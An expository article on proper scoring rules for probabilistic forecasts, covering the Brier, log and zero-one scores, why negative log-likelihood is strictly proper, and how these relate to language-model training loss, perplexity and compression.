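# Proper Scoring Rules for Training and Evaluating Probabilistic Models

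## What is a scoring rule, and when is it proper?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome of something not yet known. It may be a single number, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, or a whole distribution, such as a curve over next month's electricity demand. Weather services, economists and epidemiologists issue such forecasts, and many statistical and machine-learning models produce them. They are hard to grade. For example, if a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast was not simply wrong, because it also gave a 30% chance of a dry day.

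A scoring rule is a formula for grading probabilistic forecasts. It takes the forecast distribution and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number, treated here as a penalty, so lower is better. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but an average over many forecasts can be informative if the rule is proper. A rule is proper if forecasters cannot expect to lower their penalty by reporting anything other than the distribution they believe. With an improper rule they sometimes can, and a model fitted with such a rule can end up with the wrong probabilities however much data it has.

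### Origins

The idea came from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters who responded to verification schemes by "hedging" or "playing the system". Working out how different forecasts would affect the score was often easier than analysing the weather. To prevent this, Brier proposed having forecasters state probabilities and penalising the squared distance between those probabilities and what happened. This penalty is now called the Brier score.

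The statistician I. J. Good reached a different rule at about the same time. *Rational Decisions* (1952), which Good first gave as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentioned a connection with information theory. Statisticians trace the log score to this paper. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome.

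Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, the designer of the Lisp programming language. McCarthy (1981) described that paper in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. In the paper, a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he announces and the weather that follows. McCarthy first sought a payment rule that would lead the weatherman to report his honest probabilities. He then also required that the weatherman carry out, at his own expense, exactly those experiments that the client would have chosen. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather.

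The idea of a proper scoring rule is older than the word "proper", which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. In 1971 Leonard Savage used proper rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, in which a probability is one person's degree of belief. Carvalho (2016), in *An Overview of Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, analysed 201 articles from 1950 to 2015 and found that the most common fields of application were weather and climate, prediction markets, psychology and energy.

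### The definition

Write x for the outcome, Q for the forecast distribution and S(x, Q) for the score. If outcomes come from a distribution P, the expected score of the forecast Q is the average penalty, with each outcome weighted by its probability under P:

S(P, Q) = Σ P(x) S(x, Q), summed over all outcomes x.

For a continuous outcome an integral replaces the sum. The rule is proper if

S(P, P) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and every Q,

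and strictly proper if equality holds only when Q = P. The words "for every P" carry much of the weight, because whoever chooses the rule does not know P in advance. A formula that favours the truth for some distributions and a distortion for others is no use to them.

A full definition of a strictly proper rule names the class of distributions it covers, because a rule can be strictly proper within one class but not within a larger one. For example, Gneiting and Raftery describe the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a rule for numerical outcomes, as proper for all distributions on the real line and strictly proper for those with a finite mean.

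Multiplying all scores by the same positive number, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change which forecast is best, so it does not affect whether the rule is proper. Authors also use different sign conventions. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, and reversing every sign turns their rules into penalties.

### One event, three rules

Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and a forecaster reports probability q for it. Let x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not.

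The most obvious penalty is the absolute error, |x − q|. Its expected value is

0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q,

which falls steadily as q rises. The best report is therefore q = 1, with an expected penalty of 0.30, while the honest report of 0.7 costs 0.42. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, work through this rule, which they call the linear score, for every probability. Below one half the best report is 0, above one half it is 1, and at exactly one half all reports cost the same. A forecaster marked this way does best to round every forecast to a flat yes or no, which throws away the information that probabilities were meant to carry.

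Squaring the error repairs the fault. The expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²,

and its only minimum is at q = 0.7. The same algebra works for any probability p, with p(1 − p) in place of 0.21, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The zero-one score lies between these two cases. Its penalty is 0 if the outcome with the higher forecast probability occurs, 1 if it does not, and one half if the two probabilities are equal. The average penalty over many forecasts is the error rate of a classifier.

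| Report q | Absolute error | Brier score | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The zero-one score is proper because no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is not strictly proper, because when the honest report is above one half, every other report above one half has the same expected score. The error rate alone therefore cannot distinguish a forecaster who reports 0.7 from one who reports 0.99.

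For a binary event, calculus gives a quick check of whether a scoring rule is proper. Let S₁(q) be the penalty when the event happens and S₀(q) the penalty when it does not. If the expected score has its minimum at the true probability, its slope there must be zero. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that this requires S₀′(q)/S₁′(q) to equal −q/(1 − q) at every q. For the Brier score, the ratio is 2q divided by −2(1 − q), which satisfies the condition. The log score satisfies it too. For the absolute error, the ratio is always −1, which satisfies the condition only at q = 0.5.

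Jolliffe and Stephenson derived the condition to show that propriety conflicts with equitability, another property some meteorologists wanted scores to have. A score is equitable if all forecasters without skill, such as those who issue the same probability every day, have the same expected score. Equitability requires the slope ratio to be constant in q, while propriety requires it to vary, so no rule that averages separate penalties for each forecast can have both properties. Jolliffe and Stephenson regard propriety as more fundamental. Choosing it over equitability means that no single score can serve as the threshold for skill.

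Improper rules can look sensible when the outcome is a number. In *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Lindgren (2026) considers a forecast with mean μ and variance σ² for an outcome x. The squared error (x − μ)² is proper but not strictly so, because any forecast with the right mean attains the minimum expected penalty, whatever its spread. An early attempt to account for the spread added the variance as a second penalty, giving (x − μ)² + σ². If the outcome really has mean 0 and variance 1, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 2, while a forecast of exactly 0 with no uncertainty has an expected penalty of 1. The added term therefore rewards forecasters for reporting no uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery found statisticians using the same formula under the name "predictive model choice criterion".

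### Entropy and divergence

Even the honest forecast in the example has an expected Brier score of 0.21. That remainder comes from the event, which nobody can predict with certainty from a probability of 0.7. The entropy of a rule is the expected score of the true distribution,

H(P) = S(P, P),

and the divergence of a rule is the expected extra cost of forecasting Q when P is true,

D(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − H(P).

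For the Brier score of a binary event, the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (q − p)². With p = 0.7, a report of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, of which 0.21 is entropy and 0.04 is divergence. A report of 1 has the same entropy and a divergence of 0.09. For the log score, the entropy is the Shannon entropy and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

A scoring rule is proper if D(P, Q) is never negative, and strictly proper if, in addition, D(P, Q) is zero only at Q = P. The absolute error is not proper, because the honest score is 0.42 and the score at q = 1 is 0.30, which gives a divergence of 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. A divergence behaves somewhat like a distance, but D(P, Q) and D(Q, P) differ in general, although they are equal for the Brier score.

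This split helps us interpret scores. A forecaster who gives the exact probability of a 0.7 event has an expected score of 0.21, and one who gives the exact probability of a 0.95 event has an expected score of 0.0475. The two forecasters are equally good, but the second has an event that is easier to predict. From real data we can estimate only the sum of entropy and divergence, because computing the entropy would require knowing P. When two forecasts are for the same events, however, the entropy cancels, and the difference between their expected scores is exactly the difference between their divergences.

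### One inequality, two uses

The inequality S(P, P) ≤ S(P, Q) holds whatever P represents, so the same scoring rules can be used to elicit people's probabilities and to fit models.

If P is what a forecaster believes, then under a strictly proper rule they minimize their expected penalty by reporting P. The belief may still be badly mistaken, since the rule only removes the incentive to misstate it. The argument also assumes that the forecaster is risk neutral, caring only about the expected score, as Carvalho (2015) makes explicit in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports 0.7 will receive a penalty of either 0.09 or 0.49, while reporting 0.5 guarantees a penalty of 0.25. The honest report has the lower expected penalty, but a cautious forecaster might still prefer the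 certain 0.25.

Let P be the distribution that produces the data, and let Q range over the distributions that a model can express. We can't compute S(P, Q) directly because P is unknown, but for a fixed Q the average score on the data approaches it as the data accumulate. If an event happened in seven of ten observations, the average Brier score of a constant forecast q is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is minimised at q = 0.7. The average absolute error on the same observations is minimised at q = 1, and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

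Gneiting and Raftery state the general result that, if the model family contains the true distribution and suitable regularity conditions hold, the parameter value with the best average score approaches the true one as the sample grows. Choosing the parameter this way with the log score is maximum likelihood estimation. The result requires a strictly proper score, since under the zero-one score every q above one half would fit the ten observations equally well. The family must also contain P because a model that cannot represent P will not converge to it, however much data is used to fit it.

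In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten days. The best constant forecast was a 0.3 chance of rain, which scored 0.42. (Brier summed over both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the values used here, so this is the familiar 0.21.) A constant forecast of 0.2, representing the long-run climate, scored 0.44. The ten forecasts actually issued varied from day to day and scored 0.19, and most of the improvement came from distinguishing rainy days from dry ones.

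### Forecasts that depend on inputs

Most models forecast an outcome from an input, such as tomorrow's rain from today's pressure or a diagnosis from a scan. The target is then the conditional distribution, which gives a distribution of the outcome for each value of the input. Let X be the input, Y the outcome, P_x the true distribution of Y when X = x, and Q_x the model's forecast at that input. Training and testing both use the average of S(Y, Q_X) over input-outcome pairs.

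Waghmare and Ziegel prove that a rule is strictly proper exactly when, for every such pair of variables, the true conditional distributions are the only minimiser of this average. If the rule is strictly proper, the average score over outcomes at a fixed input x, S(P_x, Q_x), is lowest only at Q_x = P_x. Since this holds at every input, the true conditional distributions are also the only minimiser of the average over inputs. For the converse, when the input never varies, the condition reduces to the original definition of strict propriety.

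Suppose, for example, that half of all days are cloudy, with a 0.7 chance of rain, and half are clear, with a 0.2 chance. A forecaster who looks at the sky and reports these probabilities expects a Brier score of (0.21 + 0.16)/2 = 0.185. One who ignores the sky and always reports the overall rate of 0.45 expects 0.2475. The second forecaster has the overall frequency of rain exactly right but expects a worse score, because the target is now the probability of rain given the sky.

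Minimising a strictly proper score recovers the whole distribution of the outcome at each input, much as minimising squared error in regression recovers the mean. By the theorem's converse, only strictly proper scores guarantee this. The recovered distribution is unique except on a set of inputs with probability zero, where a model could forecast anything without changing its expected score.

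## Why is the negative log-likelihood proper?

The log score is the penalty

S(x, Q) = −ln q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that the forecast Q gave to the outcome x, or the density if the outcome is continuous. A forecast that gave the outcome a probability of 1 scores 0, one that gave it 0.5 scores 0.693, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.605. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural and the bit when it has base 2. Added up over a data set, these scores are the negative log-likelihood.

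### The proof

The proof that the log score is strictly proper needs only one fact about logarithms. For every t > 0,

ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1.

The gap t − 1 − ln t has slope 1 − 1/t, which is negative below t = 1 and positive above it, so the gap has its only minimum at t = 1, where it is zero.

Now let P be the true distribution and Q any forecast, over a finite set of outcomes. If Q gives zero probability to something that can happen, its expected score is infinite and cannot beat the honest one. Otherwise, subtract the expected score of Q from that of P, with every sum running over the outcomes that have p(x) > 0:

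S(P, P) − S(P, Q) = Σ p(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)]

≤ Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1]

= Σ q(x) − 1

≤ 0.

The second line applies the inequality to each outcome with t = q(x)/p(x). The third holds because the true probabilities sum to one, and the last holds because the forecast probabilities sum to at most one. So S(P, P) ≤ S(P, Q), and the log score is proper.

The negative log-likelihood is strictly proper because the second line is an equality only if q(x)/p(x) = 1 at every outcome with p(x) > 0. The probabilities Q assigns to these outcomes then add up to one, so Q assigns zero probability to all other outcomes, and Q = P.

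For densities, the argument is the same with integrals in place of sums. Equality now means that q and p agree except on a set of values with probability zero, so they describe the same distribution. When there are infinitely many outcomes, the argument also requires the entropy of P to be finite. If it is infinite, every forecast, including the honest one, has an infinite expected score, so expected scores cannot distinguish between forecasts.

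### Why the forecast has to be normalised

The last step fails without the condition on the sum of q(x). For example, a "forecast" that gives probability 1 to every outcome scores −ln 1 = 0 whatever happens. Pettigrew (2020), in *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy*, raised this as a problem for philosophers who want to derive the laws of probability from accuracy, since they cannot assume at the start that degrees of belief sum to one. Adding the sum of all the stated numbers to the penalty fixes this. The inequality ln t ≤ t − 1 shows that the resulting "enhanced" score, −ln q(x) + Σ q(y), has its lowest expected value at q = p even among unnormalised forecasts. For genuine probabilities, the extra term always equals 1 and makes no difference.

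Neural networks usually meet the condition by construction. The network produces an unrestricted number z(x) for each outcome, and a function called the softmax exponentiates these numbers and divides by their total, as Aboulalaâ (2026) describes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The log score then becomes

−z(x) + ln Σ exp z(y).

If training used only the first term, the network could lower its loss without limit by raising every z(y) together. The second term cancels any such gain. Computing it requires a total over all outcomes, so the log score can't be computed from probabilities known only up to a constant factor.

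The proof also covers forecasts whose probabilities sum to less than one, and the shortfall only worsens their score. If the probabilities sum to 0.9, the score is always ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats worse than it would be after rescaling. A text generator can in principle have this fault, because if it has some chance of never stopping, the probabilities of all finite texts sum to less than one. However, Aboulalaâ notes that the usual model families do not have this problem.

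### Cross-entropy, entropy and divergence

The expected log score is called the cross-entropy. Writing −ln q(x) as −ln p(x) + ln[p(x)/q(x)] splits it in two:

S(P, Q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)].

The first sum is the Shannon entropy and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the forecast gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

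| Outcome | Truth | Forecast | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.255 | 0.347 | −0.091 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.461 | 0.322 | 0.139 |
| Total (rounded) | 1 | 1 | 1.077 | 1.030 | 0.047 |

The first divergence term is negative because the forecast overstates the probability of A, so its loss is lower than the true distribution's when A occurs. Its loss is higher when C occurs, because it gave C half the true probability. The proof guarantees only that the sum of the terms cannot be negative. Swapping the true distribution and the forecast changes the divergence from 0.047 to 0.040, so the penalty for an error depends on which distribution is true.

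The same quantities measure how much a piece of information is worth to a forecaster. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define the dependence between an outcome and another variable as the expected fall in entropy when the forecaster learns that variable. For the log score, this is the mutual information. In the earlier example, half the days are cloudy, with a 0.7 chance of rain, and half are clear, with a 0.2 chance. A forecaster who always reports the overall rate of 0.45 expects a log score of 0.688 nats. One who looks at the sky first expects 0.556, so looking lowers the expected score by about 0.133 nats a day.

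### From the next token to the whole text

A language model forecasts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The chain rule of probability says that the probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities:

q(x₁, …, x_T) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

The logarithm turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum, so the log score of a text is the sum of its next-token log scores. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the scores are 1.609, 0.693 and 2.303. Their sum is 4.605, which equals −ln 0.01, the score of the whole text. The usual training loss is computed from next-token predictions, but by this identity it is also a strictly proper score for the distribution over entire texts.

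The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions over texts splits in the same way. Aboulalaâ writes it as a sum of next-token divergences, each averaged over the contexts that precede the token. Those contexts come from the data, not from the model's output. Training therefore puts little weight on contexts that are rare in real text, so a model can predict poorly there with almost no effect on its loss.

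*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses the identity to relate loss per token to divergence over whole documents. If two models' expected losses differ by 0.01 nats per token on documents of 1,000 tokens, their divergences from the true distribution of documents differ by 10 nats. The paper also bounds how well any yes-or-no test that reads k tokens after a real prefix can distinguish the model's continuation from the real one. Averaged over positions, the test's rates of "yes" on the two continuations differ by at most √(kδ/2), where δ is the model's divergence per token in nats. For k = 20 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.1.

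Predicting tokens is equivalent to predicting texts only if we ignore computation. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can produce such texts easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number. Propriety determines which forecast is best, but it does not guarantee that a model of a given size can compute that forecast or that training will find it.

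The Brier score is not additive in this way. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) gives an example with two forecasters who both treat rain in New York and rain in Tokyo as independent. One gives rain a probability of 1/2 in each city, while the other gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. It rains in both cities.

| Way of scoring | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
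| Brier, cities scored separately and added | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Brier, four joint outcomes | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Log score, either way | 1.386 | 1.322 |

The second forecaster gets the better Brier score if we score the cities separately, but the first does if we score the joint outcomes. Each forecaster's log score is the same both ways.

For text, scoring the joint outcome with the Brier score is also impractical. It requires the sum of squared probabilities over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^T texts of length T. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid this by applying rules such as the Brier score to each next-token forecast and adding the results. The summed loss is still strictly proper, because a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution over texts right.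 However, it equals the score of the whole text only for the log score.

### Perplexity and code length

Researchers often report a language model's log score as its perplexity, the exponential of the average score per token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens has a perplexity of k, so perplexity is an effective count of equally likely choices. In the three-outcome example, the forecast has a perplexity of 2.94, and the true distribution has a perplexity of 2.80.

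Perplexity ranks models in the same order as the average log score, provided that the models divide the text into the same tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total negative log-likelihood of 600 nats, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. Their perplexities are 20.1 and 11.0.

In base 2, the log score is also a length in bits. *Arithmetic coding* turns a forecast into a lossless compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice that belongs to the actual token, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final slice is q(x), the probability the model gives the text, and naming a point inside it takes at most about two bits more than −log₂ q(x). The receiver runs the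 same model and repeats the divisions to recover the text. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes compressors for text, images and audio that combine arithmetic coding with large language models. Minimising log loss is equivalent to minimising the length of the encoding, provided the sender and receiver both already have the model, so that its size is not counted.

Coding a thousand outcomes with the forecast in the table would take about 1,554 bits on average, while a code based on the true probabilities would take about 1,485. The difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in bits. No code can average fewer bits than the entropy, for the same reason that no normalised forecast can score better than it. For every message to be decodable, the codeword lengths ℓ(x) must satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1, which is the condition on the sum of q(x) with q(x) = 2^(−ℓ(x)).

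### Locality

The log score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Rules with this property are called local. The Brier score for three or more outcomes is not local, because it also depends on how the forecast divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes.

Locality alone does not make a rule proper. The penalty 1 − q(x), which for a single event is the improper absolute error, is local too. In fact very few local rules are proper. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, is the standard source for the result that, with more than two outcomes, every smooth, proper and local rule has the form

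S(x, Q) = a(x) − λ ln q(x), with λ > 0.

The term a(x) depends only on the outcome and λ only sets the scale, so this is the log score in all but name.

Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof. Write s(x, u) for the penalty when x occurs after receiving probability u, and s′ for its slope in u. A general theorem says that a smooth proper rule can be recovered from its entropy H by

S(y, P) = H(P) + h(y) − Σ p(x) h(x),

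where h(y) is the rate at which H changes as p(y) increases. For a local rule, H(P) = Σ p(x) s(x, p(x)), and the product rule gives h(y) = s(y, p(y)) + p(y) s′(y, p(y)). Putting this into the formula and cancelling leaves

p(y) s′(y, p(y)) = Σ p(x)² s′(x, p(x)).

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so the left-hand side must have the same value for every outcome. Suppose two outcomes have probabilities u and v. If there is a third outcome, we can vary u and keep v fixed by adjusting the third probability. The left-hand side for the second outcome then stays the same, so the left-hand side for the first cannot depend on u. Calling this constant −λ gives a slope of −λ/u, and integrating gives a(y) − λ ln u.

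With only two outcomes, u and v cannot vary independently, because v must equal 1 − u. The probability of what happened then fixes the whole forecast, so every binary rule is local, including both the Brier score and the log score. The theorem depends less on smoothness than on having a third outcome. McCutcheon proves it without assuming smoothness, for rules that apply one decreasing penalty function to every outcome, and also gives a strictly proper binary rule whose penalty jumps at 1/3 and 2/3. The theorem rules out any use of the density's slope at the outcome, and Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, found further proper rules by allowing it.

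People disagree about whether a scoring rule should be local. McCutcheon argues that it should, and imagines an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy gives heads, tails-and-six and tails-and-not-six probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Beatrice gives them 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. Under the Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, Amy's penalty is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. Under the log score, their penalties are equal because both gave heads a probability of 0.7.

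The opposing argument is that when outcomes have an order, the log score gives no credit for near misses. Suppose the temperature is 20 degrees, and two forecasts each gave that value a probability of 0.1. One put the rest on 19 and 21 degrees, the other on 0 and 40. Both get a log score of 2.303. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that give such credit. The log score may not separate these forecasters on a short record, but over many days it usually will, because some days will be 19 or 21 degrees and the first forecaster will have given those values high probabilities.

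### The infinite penalty

As q(x) approaches zero, −ln q(x) grows without limit. If a forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that then happens, its score is infinite, and so is the average score of any set of forecasts that includes it, however good the others are.

A forecaster who reports their true beliefs never expects an infinite score. Their expected score is the entropy of their forecast, and Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, point out that this is finite although the score itself is unbounded. A rare event has a large penalty, but −p ln p tends to zero with p, and with m outcomes the entropy is at most ln m. The expected score is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur. For example, the simplest model of a text corpus, which gives each passage its frequency in the corpus, has the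 lowest possible log score on the training data but an infinite score on the first new passage. A softmax avoids exact zeros because exponentials are always positive.

Several writers have objected to the log score's infinite penalty. McCutcheon quotes Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who proved an early version of the locality theorem in 1966 but thought the rule impossible to use in practice because a teacher cannot give a student a mark of minus infinity. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to assign zero probability to an extremely improbable event. He also found it too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which people rarely have good grounds to estimate.

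McCutcheon replies that someone who gives an event zero probability should be willing to lose any number of bets on it, and that the penalty for any nonzero probability is manageable. If an event given one chance in a trillion occurs, the loss is about 40 bits. Errors about rare events also matter little on average. If a coin has a 10⁻⁵ chance of landing neither heads nor tails, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ for that outcome adds about 0.0001 nats per toss to the expected loss, and even a forecast of 10⁻⁵⁰ adds only about 0.001.

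That reply is about expected scores, but Selten's worry is partly about realised ones. If the coin lands on its edge once in a test of 1,000 tosses, the forecast of 10⁻⁵⁰ scores 115 nats on that toss, which adds 0.115 nats to the forecaster's average score. That one toss can decide a comparison between two forecasters who were equally good on the other 999.

### Densities and units

For a continuous outcome, the log score uses a density, which is probability per unit and can be larger than 1, so the score can be negative. A forecast spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has a density of 10 there and scores −2.303 if the outcome falls inside.

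The value also depends on the unit. Changing temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit stretches the scale by a factor of 1.8 and divides every density by 1.8, so every forecast's score rises by ln 1.8 = 0.588 and the differences between forecasts stay the same. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proves this for any smooth one-to-one change of variable x* = φ(x). Each score shifts by ln |φ′(x)|, which may vary from one outcome to another but is the same for all forecasts of that outcome. In any units, an average difference of one bit therefore means that one forecast gave the outcomes twice the density that the other did, in geometric mean.

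The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) lacks this property when the change of variable is not a simple rescaling. Du compares two forecasts of wind speed, then converts both to wind power, which grows with the cube of the speed. For observed speeds between 11.5 and about 11.9, one forecast has the better CRPS for speed and the other has the better CRPS for power.

The proof for densities assumed that the true distribution also has a density, but the distribution of recorded data may not have one. Suppose an archive rounds temperatures to whole degrees. A forecaster can replace a smooth curve with spikes 0.001 degrees wide at the whole numbers, keeping the same probability near each one. The density at every recorded value becomes about 1,000 times as high and the score falls by 6.9 nats, though the forecast contains no new information about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report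 that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scoring the probabilities of the recorded values instead of their densities removes the problem.

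## How are other proper scoring rules built, and what does each one penalise?

With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only smooth, local proper rule. Without the locality requirement, there is roughly one proper rule for every concave function of a probability distribution. That function is the rule's entropy, the expected score of an honest forecast.

### Entropies and their tangents

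Take an event with probability p, and let H be any smooth concave function on the interval from 0 to 1. Such a curve bends downwards, so each of its tangents lies on or above it. The tangent at q is the line

T_q(p) = H(q) + H′(q)(p − q).

To turn H into a scoring rule, use the heights of this line at its two ends as the penalties for reporting q:

S₁(q) = T_q(1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q) if the event happens,

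S₀(q) = T_q(0) = H(q) − qH′(q) if it does not.

A forecaster who reports q when the probability is p expects a penalty of pS₁(q) + (1 − p)S₀(q). Averaging the end heights of a straight line with weights p and 1 − p gives its height at p, so this expected penalty is T_q(p). The tangent never falls below the curve, and therefore

S(p, q) = T_q(p) ≥ H(p) = T_p(p) = S(p, p).

So the rule is proper, and H is its entropy. If H is strictly concave, each tangent touches the graph of H at only one point, and the rule is strictly proper. The divergence D(p, q) is the vertical gap at p between the graph and its tangent at q.

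For the Brier score, start with H(q) = q(1 − q), whose slope is 1 − 2q. Then

S₁(q) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = (1 − q)²,

S₀(q) = q(1 − q) − q(1 − 2q) = q².

The log score comes from the Shannon entropy, H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The slope of H is ln(1 − q) − ln q, and the same two formulas give S₁(q) = −ln q and S₀(q) = −ln(1 − q).

Every proper binary rule with finite penalties can be built from the tangents to a concave entropy curve. For a fixed report q, the expected score is a straight line in p. Propriety means that at each p, no line is lower than the one for q = p. The entropy at each p is therefore the minimum of these lines, which makes it concave. The line for q touches the entropy curve at p = q and never goes below it, so it is a tangent.

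If the entropy H has a corner, several tangents touch it there, and any of them gives a proper score. The zero-one score has the entropy min(p, 1 − p), which is two straight pieces with a corner at one half. All reports above one half share the same tangent, so the rule is not strictly proper. At the corner, choosing the flat tangent gives a tie a penalty of one half.

A scoring rule can be improper even when the expected score of honest forecasts is concave. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) point out in *Properization* that absolute error is an example. If the true probability is p, an honest forecaster expects an absolute error of 2p(1 − p), twice the entropy of the Brier score. For a fixed report of q = 0.7, the expected absolute error is a line in p with slope −0.4, but the honest curve has slope −0.8 at p = 0.7. The line therefore crosses the curve, and for some values of p, reporting 0.7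 gives a lower expected error than reporting p.

With more than two outcomes, the tangent line becomes a tangent plane, and the rule is the formula used earlier to prove the locality theorem:

S(x, Q) = H(Q) + h(x) − Σ q(y) h(y),

where h(x) is the slope of H as q(x) increases. According to Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, McCarthy stated this characterisation in 1956, and Hendrickson and Buehler proved it in 1971. Savage published a version for finitely many outcomes in the same year. Gneiting and Raftery extended it to general outcome spaces. Their theorem covers "regular" rules, which for finitely many outcomes means that a penalty can be infinite only if the forecast gave zero probability to what happened.

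Because the entropy is concave, extra information used honestly cannot raise the expected penalty. In the earlier example of cloudy and clear days, the forecaster who ignored the sky had an expected Brier score equal to the entropy at 0.45. The forecaster who looked had an expected score equal to the average of the entropies at 0.7 and 0.2, which concavity guarantees is no larger.

The theorem also rules out many plausible penalties. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that among the powers |x − q|^r only r = 2 is proper. If we cube the error and the event has probability 0.7, the best report is 0.604, because cubing penalises large errors so heavily that moving the report towards 0.5 lowers the expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that, for a binary event, a proper rule's divergence is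 symmetric in p and q only if it is a multiple of (p − q)². Waghmare and Ziegel note that some popular distances between distributions, such as the total variation and Hellinger distances, do not come from any proper rule.

Adding a straight line to H tilts the curve and its tangents together, so the gaps between them stay the same. Forbes uses this to give a rule any "baseline", meaning the distribution with the highest entropy, by subtracting from each score the score that the baseline forecast would have received. This does not change the best report on any given day. If the baseline is a 0.3 chance of rain, for example, a forecaster who always reports 0.3 scores zero every day, and a forecaster with a negative total has beaten the baseline.

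### Charging for the best action

People often want a forecast because they have a decision to make. Dawid and Musio describe how to turn any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. Let L(x, a) be the loss from action a when the outcome is x, and let L(P, a) be its average when x comes from P. Let a_P be the action with the lowest average loss under P. Now let the forecast Q choose its best action, a_Q, and charge the forecaster whatever loss results:

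S(x, Q) = L(x, a_Q).

The proof that this is proper takes two lines:

S(P, Q) = L(P, a_Q)

≥ L(P, a_P) = S(P, P).

The inequality holds because a_P is, by definition, the best action under P. If several actions tie for best, we can pick any of them, as long as the same forecast always gets the same action. The entropy of the rule is the lowest expected loss achievable when the outcome comes from P. Each action's expected loss is a straight line (or plane) in P, so the entropy is again the lower edge of a family of lines, and the line for a_P is a tangent to it at P.

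Suppose a fruit grower can protect a crop from frost at a cost of 1, and frost would do damage of 4 to an unprotected crop. Protection is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 0.25. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.2 leaves the crop unprotected, with an expected loss of 2.8. Forecasts of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.99 all lead the grower to protect the crop, with a loss of 1, so scoring forecasts by the grower's loss is proper but not strictly proper.

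A scoring rule built from a decision problem is strictly proper if each distribution has only one best action and different distributions always lead to different actions. If two distributions lead to the same action, they receive the same score whatever the outcome, so the rule cannot be strictly proper.

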